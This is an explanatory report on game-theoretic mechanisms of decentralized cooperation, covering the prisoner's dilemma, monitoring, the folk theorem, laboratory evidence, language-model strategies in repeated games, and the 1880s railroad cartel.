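# How self-interested agents cooperate without a central coordinator, and what each mechanism requires them to know

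## Why separate agents fail to cooperate, and what they can know of one another

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. An agent is anything that chooses among actions and prefers some results to others, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. Two firms that could both charge a high price face a social dilemma, and so do villagers who have to pay for the upkeep of a shared well. Most of the terms for these situations, and for the ways agents sometimes get out of them with nobody in charge, come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

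### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest social dilemma has two players and two actions. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised a game of this kind in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker then gave it a story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. Confessing reduces each suspect's punishment whatever the other does, but both are punished more severely if both confess than if both keep silent.

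The dilemma does not depend on the prison story and is clearer in numbers. In the version below, which *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to test AI systems, "cooperate" corresponds to keeping silent and "defect" to confessing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

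If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns A 1 more in both cases, so it is A's best choice whatever A expects B to do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 2. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so when both defect, each saves 1 but misses out on 2.

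This argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A doesn't need to know what B wants, or even whether B is rational. The failure to cooperate therefore doesn't come from a misunderstanding, and if the two meet only once, learning more about B's motives would not give A a reason to cooperate.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random among their actions. In the table, either player gains 1 by switching from mutual cooperation to defection. If only one player cooperates, that player gains 1 by defecting too. From mutual defection, a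 player who switches alone falls from 1 to 0. Both would gain if they switched together, but the definition covers only changes by one agent at a time. That restriction fits the setting Nash had in mind, in which each participant acts without collaborating or communicating with the others.

### Public goods and shared resources

The same structure appears in larger groups. A public good is something that is hard to exclude anyone from and that one person's use does not diminish, such as a weather forecast or the security of a town. Tewolde and colleagues model it with three players who each hold one unit and can either keep it or put it into a common pot. The pot grows by half and is then split equally among all three, whether or not they contributed. A contributor gets back only 0.5 from their own unit, so keeping it is always better for them by 0.5. Each player ends with 1.5 if all three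 contribute and with 1 if none does. A lone hold-out gets the most, 2, while the two contributors end with 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed.

When someone takes from a shared resource, which economists call a common-pool resource, less is left for everyone else. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), gives groundwater basins, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems as examples. The best-known account of how such resources are overused is Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which herdsmen graze cattle on an open pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it, while all the herdsmen share the cost of the overgrazing. Suppose ten herdsmen use the pasture, and one more cow earns its owner 1 but does damage worth 2. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, 0.2, so he adds the cow, and the other nine have the same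 reason to add one.

A pasture differs from a public good in two ways. In the three-player game above, the group does best when everyone contributes everything, but leaving a pasture entirely ungrazed would waste it, so the herdsmen have to agree on how much grazing is right before anyone can tell restraint from waste. The gain from cheating also depends on what the others do. A player who holds back a contribution gains 0.5 however many others contribute, whereas a herdsman gains more from an extra cow when the others have grazed less and left more grass, so successful restraint makes cheating more attractive.

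### Patience and monitoring

Most agents in such situations meet more than once, so they can respond in later rounds to what others did earlier. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round relative to this one. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 2 counts as 1.8 now if it comes in the next round and 1.62 if it comes in the round after that. One can also read δ as the chance that there is a next round. The two readings are equivalent, as Nash noted in comments on Flood and Dresher's work. On the second reading, a δ of 0.9 means the relationship lasts ten rounds on average. A high δ is usually called "patience", but δ also depends on how likely the relationship is to continue, so a calm manager whose firm will probably be bankrupt by spring has a low δ.

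The deviation gain is what an agent earns immediately by breaking a cooperative arrangement while the others keep to it. It is 1 (3 minus 2) in the prisoner's dilemma above and 0.5 in the public goods game. Repetition can sustain cooperation only if an agent expects to lose more later, in discounted terms, than it gains now by deviating. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient agents can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome this way, provided that what they observe meets certain conditions.

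Cooperation depends heavily on those conditions, because nobody can respond to a defection that leaves no trace. Economists distinguish three kinds of monitoring, which *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) sets out formally. Under perfect monitoring, every agent sees all the other agents' actions, as when two players turn their cards face up after each round.

Under public monitoring, all agents see the same, often noisy, signal of what was done. Examples are the market price, for firms that choose how much to produce, and the pollution level of a common water source, for the people who live along it. A low price may mean that a rival has flooded the market or that customers are buying less. The firms may not know which, but each knows that the others see the same price, so they can at least react together.

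Under private monitoring, agents lose that common ground, because each sees only its own signal and does not know what the others saw. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) gives secret price cutting as the leading example. A firm cannot see the discounts its rivals offer, but its own sales give an imperfect indication of them. If its sales fall and it cuts its price in retaliation, a rival whose own sales held up cannot tell this punishment from an unprovoked attack. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) attributes the mathematical difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information.

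Private signals can be free of noise. In one standard model that Wolitzky surveys, agents meet in random pairs, and each sees perfectly what its current partner does but nothing of what happens in other pairs, so the information is scattered across the population. When a large group watches a single public number, such as the pollution level, everyone has the same information, but each resident's effect on the number shrinks as the group grows, until people can infer almost nothing from it about any one resident. Perfect monitoring avoids both problems, but Wolitzky considers it a strong assumption even for a small group and an extreme one for a large group.

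### Four things an agent may not know

Monitoring concerns what the other agents do. An agent may also not know their payoffs, their patience, or their policy parameters, which are the numbers or code that determine how a program behaves. It helps to distinguish these four because an agent can know one of them exactly and know nothing about the rest.

In the original game, each agent had reason to defect whatever the other's payoffs were. This is no longer true for B if its payoff for defecting alone falls from 3 to 1.5. B now prefers to cooperate if A cooperates (2 against 1.5) and to defect if A defects (1 against 0). A's payoffs have not changed, so A still defects whatever B does. If B knows A's payoffs, B defects as well and both get 1, which is worse for both than cooperation. If B does not know them, B may cooperate in the hope that A will too, and get 0. Knowing another agent's payoffs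 can therefore protect an agent without helping the two cooperate.

Keeping an arrangement going tends to require more knowledge. A punishment deters only if the offender loses more from it than it gains by deviating, and a payment changes behavior only if it exceeds the recipient's cost of cooperating. These amounts are often private information, meaning facts about an agent's own costs, values or patience that the others do not know.

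Uncertainty about the other player's patience can also prevent cooperation, in a less obvious way. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2014) analyzes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player knows its own discount factor but not the other's. The payoffs differ slightly from those above, with 3 each for mutual cooperation and 4 for a lone defector. The players use grim trigger, cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever. If both discount factors were common knowledge, a δ of one third for each player would be enough for cooperation. Without that knowledge, a player well above one third may still defect because it suspects that the other is below, or because it suspects that the other doubts *its* patience, and so on through endless levels of suspicion.

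Maor and Solan show that this endless list reduces to a few conditions. Each player must be patient enough and must think it sufficiently likely that the other will cooperate. (For the whole pattern to be an equilibrium, players who defect must also think it sufficiently likely that the other will defect.) The likelihood required depends on the player's own patience. With the payoffs they use, a player with a δ of 0.5 should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so. At a δ of 0.9, about 6 percent is enough, because that player values a working relationship so much more than the unit it risks in the first round. Patience therefore makes an agent willing to take a chance on another agent's word as well as to keep its own.

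Policy parameters matter only where agents are programs or act through programs. They provide more information than a record of actions. If a program has cooperated for a hundred rounds with a cooperative partner, its record does not show how it would respond to a defection, but its code might, even before the first round. A firm has no comparable way to inspect a rival's manager. Tewolde and colleagues list games between programs that can read one another's source code among the other ways cooperation might arise. This requires someone or something to guarantee that the code each program reads is the code that runs.

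### What "no central coordinator" means

In this report, "without a central coordinator" means only that no party chooses actions for the others. The agents may still have institutions around them. A court may enforce their contracts, a public record may list what each has done, and a meter may measure how much each has used. Each of these can supply information or a penalty that the agents could not produce alone, so anyone who claims that a group cooperated without a coordinator should also say which of them the group relied on.

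On eBay, as Wolitzky describes it, buyers and sellers may live thousands of miles apart and trade only once, and courts get involved only in the worst cases of cheating. Sellers refrain from cheating mainly because they expect a bad rating to put off future buyers. Each buyer decides alone whether to trade, so nobody coordinates in the narrow sense, but the arrangement would collapse without the company that keeps the ratings.

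A mediator, in the arrangement that Tewolde and colleagues study, is a third party to which players may delegate their decisions. It observes who has delegated and then acts for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then safe and can lead to a payoff of 2 each. Although delegation is voluntary, this is central coordination, because a single party chooses for both players once they have delegated. Tewolde and colleagues define decentralization more narrowly than this report does. They call repetition "naturally decentralized" and contrast it with enforceable payment contracts as well as with mediators. Here, contracts count as working without a central coordinator because each agent still chooses its own action, though they do require an enforcer.

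Ostrom recounts that the prevailing view among economists in the mid-twentieth century left little room for anything between markets and government. It assigned private goods to markets and nearly everything else to a government that would force people to contribute and to restrain themselves. She and her colleagues instead used the idea of polycentric systems, which have many formally independent centers of decision. On this view, researchers have to find out case by case whether the centers actually work together.

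Three kinds of mechanism can make self-interested agents cooperate. In repeated dealings, an agent that defects today risks losing the others' cooperation later. Payments and prices change the payoffs so that cooperating is profitable when the agent makes its choice. Enforced norms are shared rules of conduct, and other agents, including those the breach did not harm, punish anyone who breaks them.

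"Cooperation" here refers only to the agents inside the game. If A and B are two firms and "cooperate" means charging a high price, the table describes a price-fixing cartel. The 2 that each firm earns comes from its customers, who are better off when the firms fail to cooperate. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues include a warning about collusion in their own work. Anything that helps agents observe and punish one another can help a cartel as readily as it helps a village with a well.

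## Two players who see every move: the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Repeated play is easiest to analyze when the same two players meet in every round, see all of each other's moves and do not know which round will be the last. We can then calculate exactly how patient they must be to cooperate.

### The grim-trigger condition

Suppose both players use grim trigger in the earlier game, which pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting alone, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. A player who keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, which today is worth

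2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 3 at once, but the other then defects in every later round. The best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well, so the deviator gets 1 per round from then on. The total is

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. If δ is the chance of another round, the relationship must last at least two rounds on average.

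The condition is easier to read as a comparison between the deviation gain, here 1, and the loss from punishment, here 2 − 1 = 1 in every later round. The factor δ/(1 − δ), which is the sum δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, converts a loss in every later round into its value today. Cooperation holds if

deviation gain ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × loss per round from punishment.

When δ is 0.9, the factor is 9, so a defector gives up 9 to gain 1. When δ is 0.4, the factor is only two thirds, so defecting is the better choice. Cooperation requires more patience when the temptation to defect is larger. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 3, δ would have to be at least two thirds for cooperation to last.

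The same calculation holds in every later round if nobody has yet defected, because the players face the same future each time. The threat is also credible, because after a defection each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect. The strategies therefore remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium.

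This result depends on the players not knowing which round will be last. If both knew that round ten was the last, nobody could punish a defection in it, so both would defect. Cooperation in round nine would then earn no reward in round ten, so both would defect in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. The result also depends on the players seeing defections promptly. If they discovered a defection only after two rounds, the defector would collect the extra 1 twice before the punishment began, and the minimum δ would rise from 0.5 to about 0.71.

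### What the folk theorem permits

Punishment can sustain many arrangements besides steady mutual cooperation. Average payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces them. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) defines them as individually rational if each player gets at least its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minmax payoff is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less.

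The folk theorem for perfect monitoring holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the minimum the others can hold them to. James Friedman proved a version in 1971 in which players punish by returning to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended it in 1986 to payoffs that require harsher punishments. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two versions cover the same payoffs because mutual defection is both the one-shot equilibrium and the worst that one player can impose on the other. Both versions assume that everyone sees every action, that the game has no known last round, and that the players know one another's payoffs and patience.

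The range of possible outcomes is very wide. Suppose A and B both cooperate in two rounds out of three, and in the third A defects while B cooperates. A averages 2.33 and B only 1.33, but B still does better than under permanent defection and will accept this if its δ is at least about 0.83. B is most tempted to defect in the round just before A is due to defect, when B could take 3 and avoid the coming 0. An unequal arrangement can therefore be as stable as an equal one, but the player who gets less must be more patient than an equal one would require.

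Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and it requires no patience. If the other player is going to defect whatever happens, cooperating only lowers a player's payoff by 1 in each round. The folk theorem shows that patient players *can* cooperate but gives no reason to think that they will, since they still have to settle on the same equilibrium. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) quote the economist Jean Tirole calling the multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches", and they criticize the common practice of assuming that players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

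### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for good strategies by holding tournaments between computer programs. Fourteen game theorists entered the first, in which every program played every other over a fixed number of rounds. The second drew 62 entries, some from people who had answered notices in magazines for small-computer users. Its games had a 0.99654 probability of continuing after each round, which gives an expected length of 289 rounds.

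Tit-for-tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both times. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It can never outscore its partner in a match, because it defects only after the partner has. It won on its total score over all matches, because it settled into mutual cooperation with any program willing to cooperate and lost at most one round to a program that always defected. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates at once, it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does, and it is simple enough for the other player to recognize.

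Later work qualified this result by showing that which program wins a tournament depends on which other programs enter. In a field of programs that always defect, a lone tit-for-tat player comes last, because it gets 0 in the first round of every match.

Tit-for-tat is also not subgame perfect. Say B defects once against A, and both use tit-for-tat. A then defects in the next round, B defects in the round after that, and they keep alternating, so A's payoffs run 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. If A cooperates instead of retaliating, both return to cooperation and A gets 2 in every round. A does better by not retaliating whenever δ exceeds 1/2, so players patient enough to cooperate have no incentive to carry out the punishment.

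Mistakes do even more damage. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 1.5 each instead of 2, until another accident either restores cooperation or leaves them both defecting. Under grim trigger, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. One remedy is generous tit-for-tat, which lets some defections go unpunished. Another is win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats its last move after a payoff of 2 or 3 and switches after 0 or 1. If two players use it and A defects by accident, A gets 3 and defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, both switch, and cooperation resumes two rounds after the accident. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found this strategy successful in computer simulations in 1993, but it does badly against a player who always defects, because it cooperates every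 second round.

People adapt to mistakes too, though with neither of these strategies in particular. In an experiment by Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, the computer reversed each player's choice with a probability of one in eight, and the players saw only the resulting moves. About 74 percent of play fitted strategies that either overlooked a first defection or returned to cooperation after punishing, compared with 47 percent when there were no errors. Tit-for-tat itself became rarer, falling from 15 to 7 percent, as people moved to versions that waited for two or three defections before retaliating. (Since the players could not tell an accident from a real defection, their monitoring was no longer perfect, a problem that also troubled the railroad cartel in the next case.)

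### What people do in the laboratory

While Axelrod's entrants sought a winning strategy, Dal Bó and Fréchette ask how ordinary participants play for money. They pooled 157,170 choices made by 2,415 participants in experiments from 15 papers. Most of the experiments ended each game at random, so a δ of 0.75 meant that after each round the computer added another with a probability of three quarters. Participants played many games in a sitting, usually with a new partner each time.

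Experience mattered as much as patience. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game where the gain from defecting is half the per-round loss from punishment. Raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increases cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in the first game people play, and from 20 to 81 percent by the fifteenth. People evidently learn to defect when the game is likely to end soon and to cooperate when it is likely to continue. This explains why early experiments, in which each person played one game per condition, found that repetition made little difference.

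As expected, players cooperate less when they can gain more by defecting. With the per-round loss from punishment set at 1, each extra unit of gain from defecting lowers first-round cooperation by about 8 percentage points in the first game and about 16 in the fifteenth.

The grim-trigger threshold only partly predicts behavior. In the first round of the seventh game, 14 percent of participants cooperated when δ was too low for a cooperative equilibrium. When δ was high enough, 49 percent cooperated, so about half still defected.

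One reason is that the threshold takes for granted that the other player will use grim trigger. Suppose a player thinks this has a probability of p and that otherwise the other will always defect. Opening with cooperation against a permanent defector costs 1, once. Against a grim-trigger player, cooperating is worth (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ) more than defecting, which is the difference between the two totals above. Weighing the two by their probabilities, a player should cooperate only if

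p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At a δ of 0.5, this requires certainty. The required probability falls to 67 percent at a δ of 0.6, 33 percent at 0.75, and 11 percent at 0.9. A player who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely should cooperate only if δ is at least two thirds. Game theorists call cooperation "risk dominant" when δ meets that threshold.

This stricter test predicts cooperation somewhat better. Where cooperation passed the test, 56 percent of players cooperated at the start of the seventh game and 63 percent at the start of the fifteenth, compared with 16 and 20 percent where it failed. Cooperation rates were high only in games that passed by a wide margin. How people responded to past partners also shows that beliefs matter. People were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of a game if their last partner had started by cooperating, though the new partner was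 usually a different person.

Most participants used very simple strategies. One experiment, by Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak, had payoffs equivalent to 2, 3, 1 and 0 and a δ of 0.75. An estimated 40 percent of participants used tit-for-tat, 30 percent always defected, 21 percent used grim trigger and 9 percent used suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection. When the experimenters doubled both the deviation gain and the loss from cooperating alone, the share that always defected rose to 64 percent. There were only 22 participants in the first version and 28 in the second, but in the wider data, permanent defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for most of the play in 15 of 17 treatments. Win-stay, lose-shift never had a sizable share. Hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally, so those who cooperated were generally prepared to punish.

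Kindness explains little of this cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette report one study in which people who gave more money to a stranger in a separate task also cooperated more in the repeated game, but only when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. When it could be, most participants said their main motive was to earn the most points in the long run.

### Not knowing how patient the other player is

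In the laboratory everyone knows δ, because the experimenter announces it. Outside the laboratory, a player may be unsure how patient the other is, and this uncertainty can lead both to defect. Suppose A has a δ of 0.6 and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is patient enough to cooperate. By the formula above, A needs a chance of at least 67 percent, so A defects. B has a δ of 0.9 and needs a chance of only 11 percent, but if B knows what A thinks, B knows that A will defect and so defects too.

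Cooperation can also fail when both players are patient but one is wrong about what the other believes. Suppose A is now certain that B is patient, but B still thinks there is a 95 percent chance that A doubts it. B then sees only a 5 percent chance that A will cooperate, which is below the 11 percent B needs, so B defects. If A knows this, A defects as well.

Maor and Solan show that even very accurate information about the other's patience may not be enough for cooperation. In one of their examples, each player knows that the other's discount factor is within a tiny margin of its own and is equally likely to be higher or lower. With the payoffs used here and a margin of 0.01, players with a discount factor below 0.5 defect in any case. A player at 0.505 thinks there is a one in four chance that the other is below 0.5, but it needs to be 98 percent sure that the other will cooperate, so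 it defects. By the same reasoning, everyone up to about 0.509 defects. Players slightly above 0.509 then defect too, because the other might be one of these additional defectors. The boundary keeps moving up until it reaches a discount factor of two thirds, where an even chance that the other will cooperate is enough.

Two players with a δ of 0.6 therefore cannot cooperate by grim trigger, although each knows that the other's δ is at least 0.59, well above the 0.5 that would be enough if their patience were common knowledge. A knows that B's δ is at least 0.59, and that B knows A's is at least 0.58. Each further step of "A knows that B knows" lowers this guaranteed minimum by another 0.01, so by the tenth step it is only 0.5. The boundary of two thirds is also where cooperation becomes risk dominant, because in both cases the deciding player faces even odds that the other will cooperate.

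The players lack shared certainty. Maor and Solan also consider a different kind of near-complete information, in which both players are almost certain of the true discount factors, both are almost certain that this is so, and so on. Cooperation is then possible in nearly all the cases where full information would allow it, if we accept strategies that are very nearly, though perhaps not exactly, best replies. A public statement that both players trust, and see each other hear, could therefore support cooperation better than precise private estimates.

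Players can also show each other how patient they are by how they play. In another of Maor and Solan's examples, with their payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for a lone defector, player 1 thinks player 2 is probably impatient. Player 1 defects in the first round and watches what player 2 does. A patient player 2, with a δ of 0.5, cooperates anyway and gets 0, after which both cooperate. This is worth 3 in total to player 2, compared with 2 from defecting throughout. An impatient player 2, with a δ of 0.25, could cooperate in the first round to exploit player 1 in the second, but this would be worth at most 1.08, compared with 1.33 from defecting throughout. Player 1 can believe the signal because only a patient player 2 does better by sending it.

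### Language models in the same game

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and researchers can put the same model in the same position many times. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used this to work out each model's whole strategy rather than just observe single games. They described the game neutrally, naming the options L and R, and used payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0. These payoffs again give a grim-trigger threshold of 1/2. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round.

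All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Four also always cooperated in the first round, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. The models differed more in how they responded to defection. GPT-4o played grim trigger. Llama 3.3 cooperated 13 times out of 50 with a partner that had just exploited it. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver, a strategy that retaliates once after being exploited and then offers cooperation again.

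A partner who always defects against Forgiver alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1, starting with 5. This averages 3 per round, the same as mutual cooperation, but because the 5 comes first, a partner who is even slightly impatient does better by defecting. In a game without discounting, all five models' strategies were Nash equilibria. With a 1 percent chance of stopping after each round, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 remained equilibria.

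The likely length of the game had little effect on how the models played. Pal and colleagues told them the chance that the game would end after each round, which ranged from 1 to 50 percent. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less as this chance rose, as theory predicts. Claude and Llama did not change their strategies. In games of exactly ten rounds, four of the five models cooperated to the end, and GPT-5 defected only in the last round. A player does better by defecting in a known last round, whatever the other player does, and in experiments with people cooperation falls close to zero at that point.

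This suggests that the models cooperated more out of habit than because they weighed future losses. A single added sentence could change the habit. When it told them to maximize their own points, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini almost always defected, even though game theory already assumes that every player has this goal. Newer models respond to instructions in a similar way. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares strategies that models produced when instructed to take an aggressive, neutral or cooperative attitude. Claude 4.6's cooperative strategies cooperated with one another 99 percent of the time, and its aggressive ones never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated with one another 41 percent of the time.

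Pal and colleagues also ran round-robin tournaments among the five models' strategies under 15 sets of conditions. Claude won 12 of them, mostly with Forgiver. As in Axelrod's tournaments, a strategy that determined defectors could exploit won in a field that had few of them.

None of this required the models to remember more than a round or two. In theory a longer memory cannot hurt a player, who can ignore it, and grim trigger needs only one fact about the past, whether anyone has ever defected. But in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), cooperation between language models declined with longer memory in 18 of 28 combinations of seven models and four games. Two or three copies of the same model played for up to 500 rounds and were told that each round would very probably lead to another (with a 99 percent chance, for example). The researchers varied how many past rounds the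 models could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times.

The prisoner's dilemma was the least affected game. Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round whenever they could see at least one previous round. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for one of those five, Gemma-3-12B, and for the two models whose cooperation declined.

| Past rounds visible | Gemma-3-12B | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
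|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 81.7 | 47.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 99.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 96.9 | 92.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 93.6 | 36.2 |
| 20 | 100 | 94.3 | 16.7 |
| 80 | 100 | 85.3 | 20.6 |

The first row fits the theory, since a player who cannot see the past cannot punish anyone. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to a problem similar to the one with mistakes. An occasional stray defection provokes a retaliation, and players with a long memory see both for many rounds and respond with more defections. Players with a short memory soon lose sight of both, which has much the same effect as forgiving them.

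Their best evidence for this comes from a different game, in which one player has to trust another. They kept the visible history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially. Since the length of the record had not changed, the harm came from its contents. They also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-run consequences, taken from a public goods game. The model then cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma, even with 80 rounds in view. That result is harder to interpret, because 98 percent of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

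## Railroads that saw only a noisy signal: the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886

Firms that agree to keep prices high are playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they seldom see one another's moves as clearly as players in a laboratory do. The Joint Executive Committee (JEC) was a cartel of American railroads that carried grain, flour and other provisions from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It is one of the most studied cartels, partly because it was legal and left detailed weekly records.

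### What the railroads could see

The cartel's original members were the New York Central, the Pennsylvania, and the Baltimore and Ohio. In a lecture at MIT, the economist Glenn Ellison (2022) explained why they wanted an agreement. Building a line to Chicago cost a great deal, but carrying one more load of grain cost little. If competition pushed rates down to the cost of the extra load, the railroads could never recover what they had spent on track. Yet each could win profitable traffic by charging slightly less than the others.

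The railroads hired a consultant, Albert Fink, to run their cartel. It set an official rate and allotted each member a share of the traffic (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013, *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*). The official rate for grain averaged about 25 cents per 100 pounds and ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents. Fink announced the rate, but each railroad ran its own business and decided what to charge, so the cartel had no central coordinator in the sense used here.

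Fink paid workers to count the cars leaving Chicago, which had the railroads' names on them, and the *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune* printed weekly figures. Every member therefore knew how much grain the others carried, but not what they charged, because a railroad could keep to the official rate in public and quietly offer a large shipper a discount.

If the Pennsylvania's traffic fell, a rival might have secretly cut its rate, or there might have been less grain to move. Some changes in demand were easy to allow for. Ships on the Great Lakes carried grain more cheaply than the railroads, but ice closed the route from about November to late April. Mariuzzo and Walsh's figures imply that the railroads carried about a third less grain when the lakes were open, other things being equal. Other changes were harder to interpret, and weekly shipments ranged from about 4,800 to 76,000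 tons. A fall in one railroad's share of the total was more suspicious than a fall in the total, but shares also changed by chance.

This was public monitoring with noise. The lysine producers in a later case had no such common signal.

### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984) showed in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* that price wars can keep a cartel going. Observers had usually taken them as a sign that the cartel was breaking down.

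In Green and Porter's model, several firms sell an identical product, and each chooses how much to produce. The market price depends on their total output and on a random shock to demand. Every firm sees the price, but none sees the shock or another firm's output.

The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays at or above it, each firm restricts its output, which keeps profits high. When the price falls below the trigger, all the firms switch to the output they would choose without an agreement. They keep this up for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price, and then go back to restricting output. Their output during this price war is the Cournot equilibrium, which is the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in which firms choose quantities, so no firm can gain by departing from it.

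A firm that overproduces in a normal period earns more at once but makes a price war more likely. For the agreement to hold, the gain from producing slightly more must exactly balance the expected loss from the added risk. Let m be a firm's profit in a normal period and c its profit in a price war. Let F be the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a normal period, and let a price war last T − 1 periods. The agreement is then worth

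(m − c) / (1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)F)

more to the firm than permanent competition. Frequent or long price wars reduce this value, so the firms want wars to be as rare and as short as deterrence allows. They also do better to produce a little more than a monopolist would. Near the monopoly price, a slightly lower price costs almost no profit, and it makes cheating less tempting.

In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this. When the price falls below the trigger, they can therefore work out that weak demand was the cause, but they start a price war anyway. If they did not respond to low prices with a price war, any firm could overproduce without risk, and restricting output would no longer be in anyone's interest.

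In the model, the firms must know one another's costs and agree on the trigger and the length of the punishment. Green and Porter thought this complicated enough that the firms would probably need an explicit agreement. The industry must also be stable, and the firms must be unable to single out a suspect, so any punishment falls on all of them.

Green and Porter considered the railroads of the 1880s a good example of such an industry. In an illustration with numbers close to Porter's estimates, a price war has a 2.5 percent chance of starting in any normal week and lasts ten weeks. Normal periods then last 40 weeks on average, so there is about one price war a year.

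The railroads do not fit the model exactly, because their shipments were public and their true prices were hidden, whereas the model has hidden outputs and a public price. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that the economist George Stigler described a situation like the railroads' when he first raised the problem of imperfect monitoring in 1964, although most later work followed Green and Porter. The model's reasoning still applies if traffic figures replace the market price as the signal. In the model, exact figures for each firm's output would expose a cheater, but railroads cheated by offering discounts, so even exact shipment figures left doubt about whether one had cheated.

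### Testing the model on the cartel's records

In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) asked whether ordinary changes in demand and costs could explain the railroads' rates, or whether the cartel had switched between two ways of pricing. He had 328 weeks of data, from January 1880 to April 1886. Rates and shipments affect each other, so he had to separate the two effects. He used the opening and closing of the Great Lakes to shipping, which changed the demand for rail freight but, he assumed, not the way the cartel set its rates. He also used the price wars, which changed rates but not how much grain people wanted to move at a given rate.

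Porter identified price wars in two ways. One relied on press reports. The other treated the price wars as unobserved and used a statistical method to sort the weeks into two groups, according to which of two pricing rules fitted them better. Porter rejected the hypothesis that the cartel had never switched between the two rules. The statistical method fitted the data better than the press reports did and classified about 28 percent of the weeks as price wars, according to Ellison's MIT lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition* (2022). The figure based on press reports was 38 percent.

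Mariuzzo and Walsh repeated Porter's regressions and found that rates were about 44 percent higher in weeks that the press described as cooperative than in other weeks, after allowing for shipments, season and changes in the cartel's membership and lines. With the statistical classification, the difference was about 87 percent.

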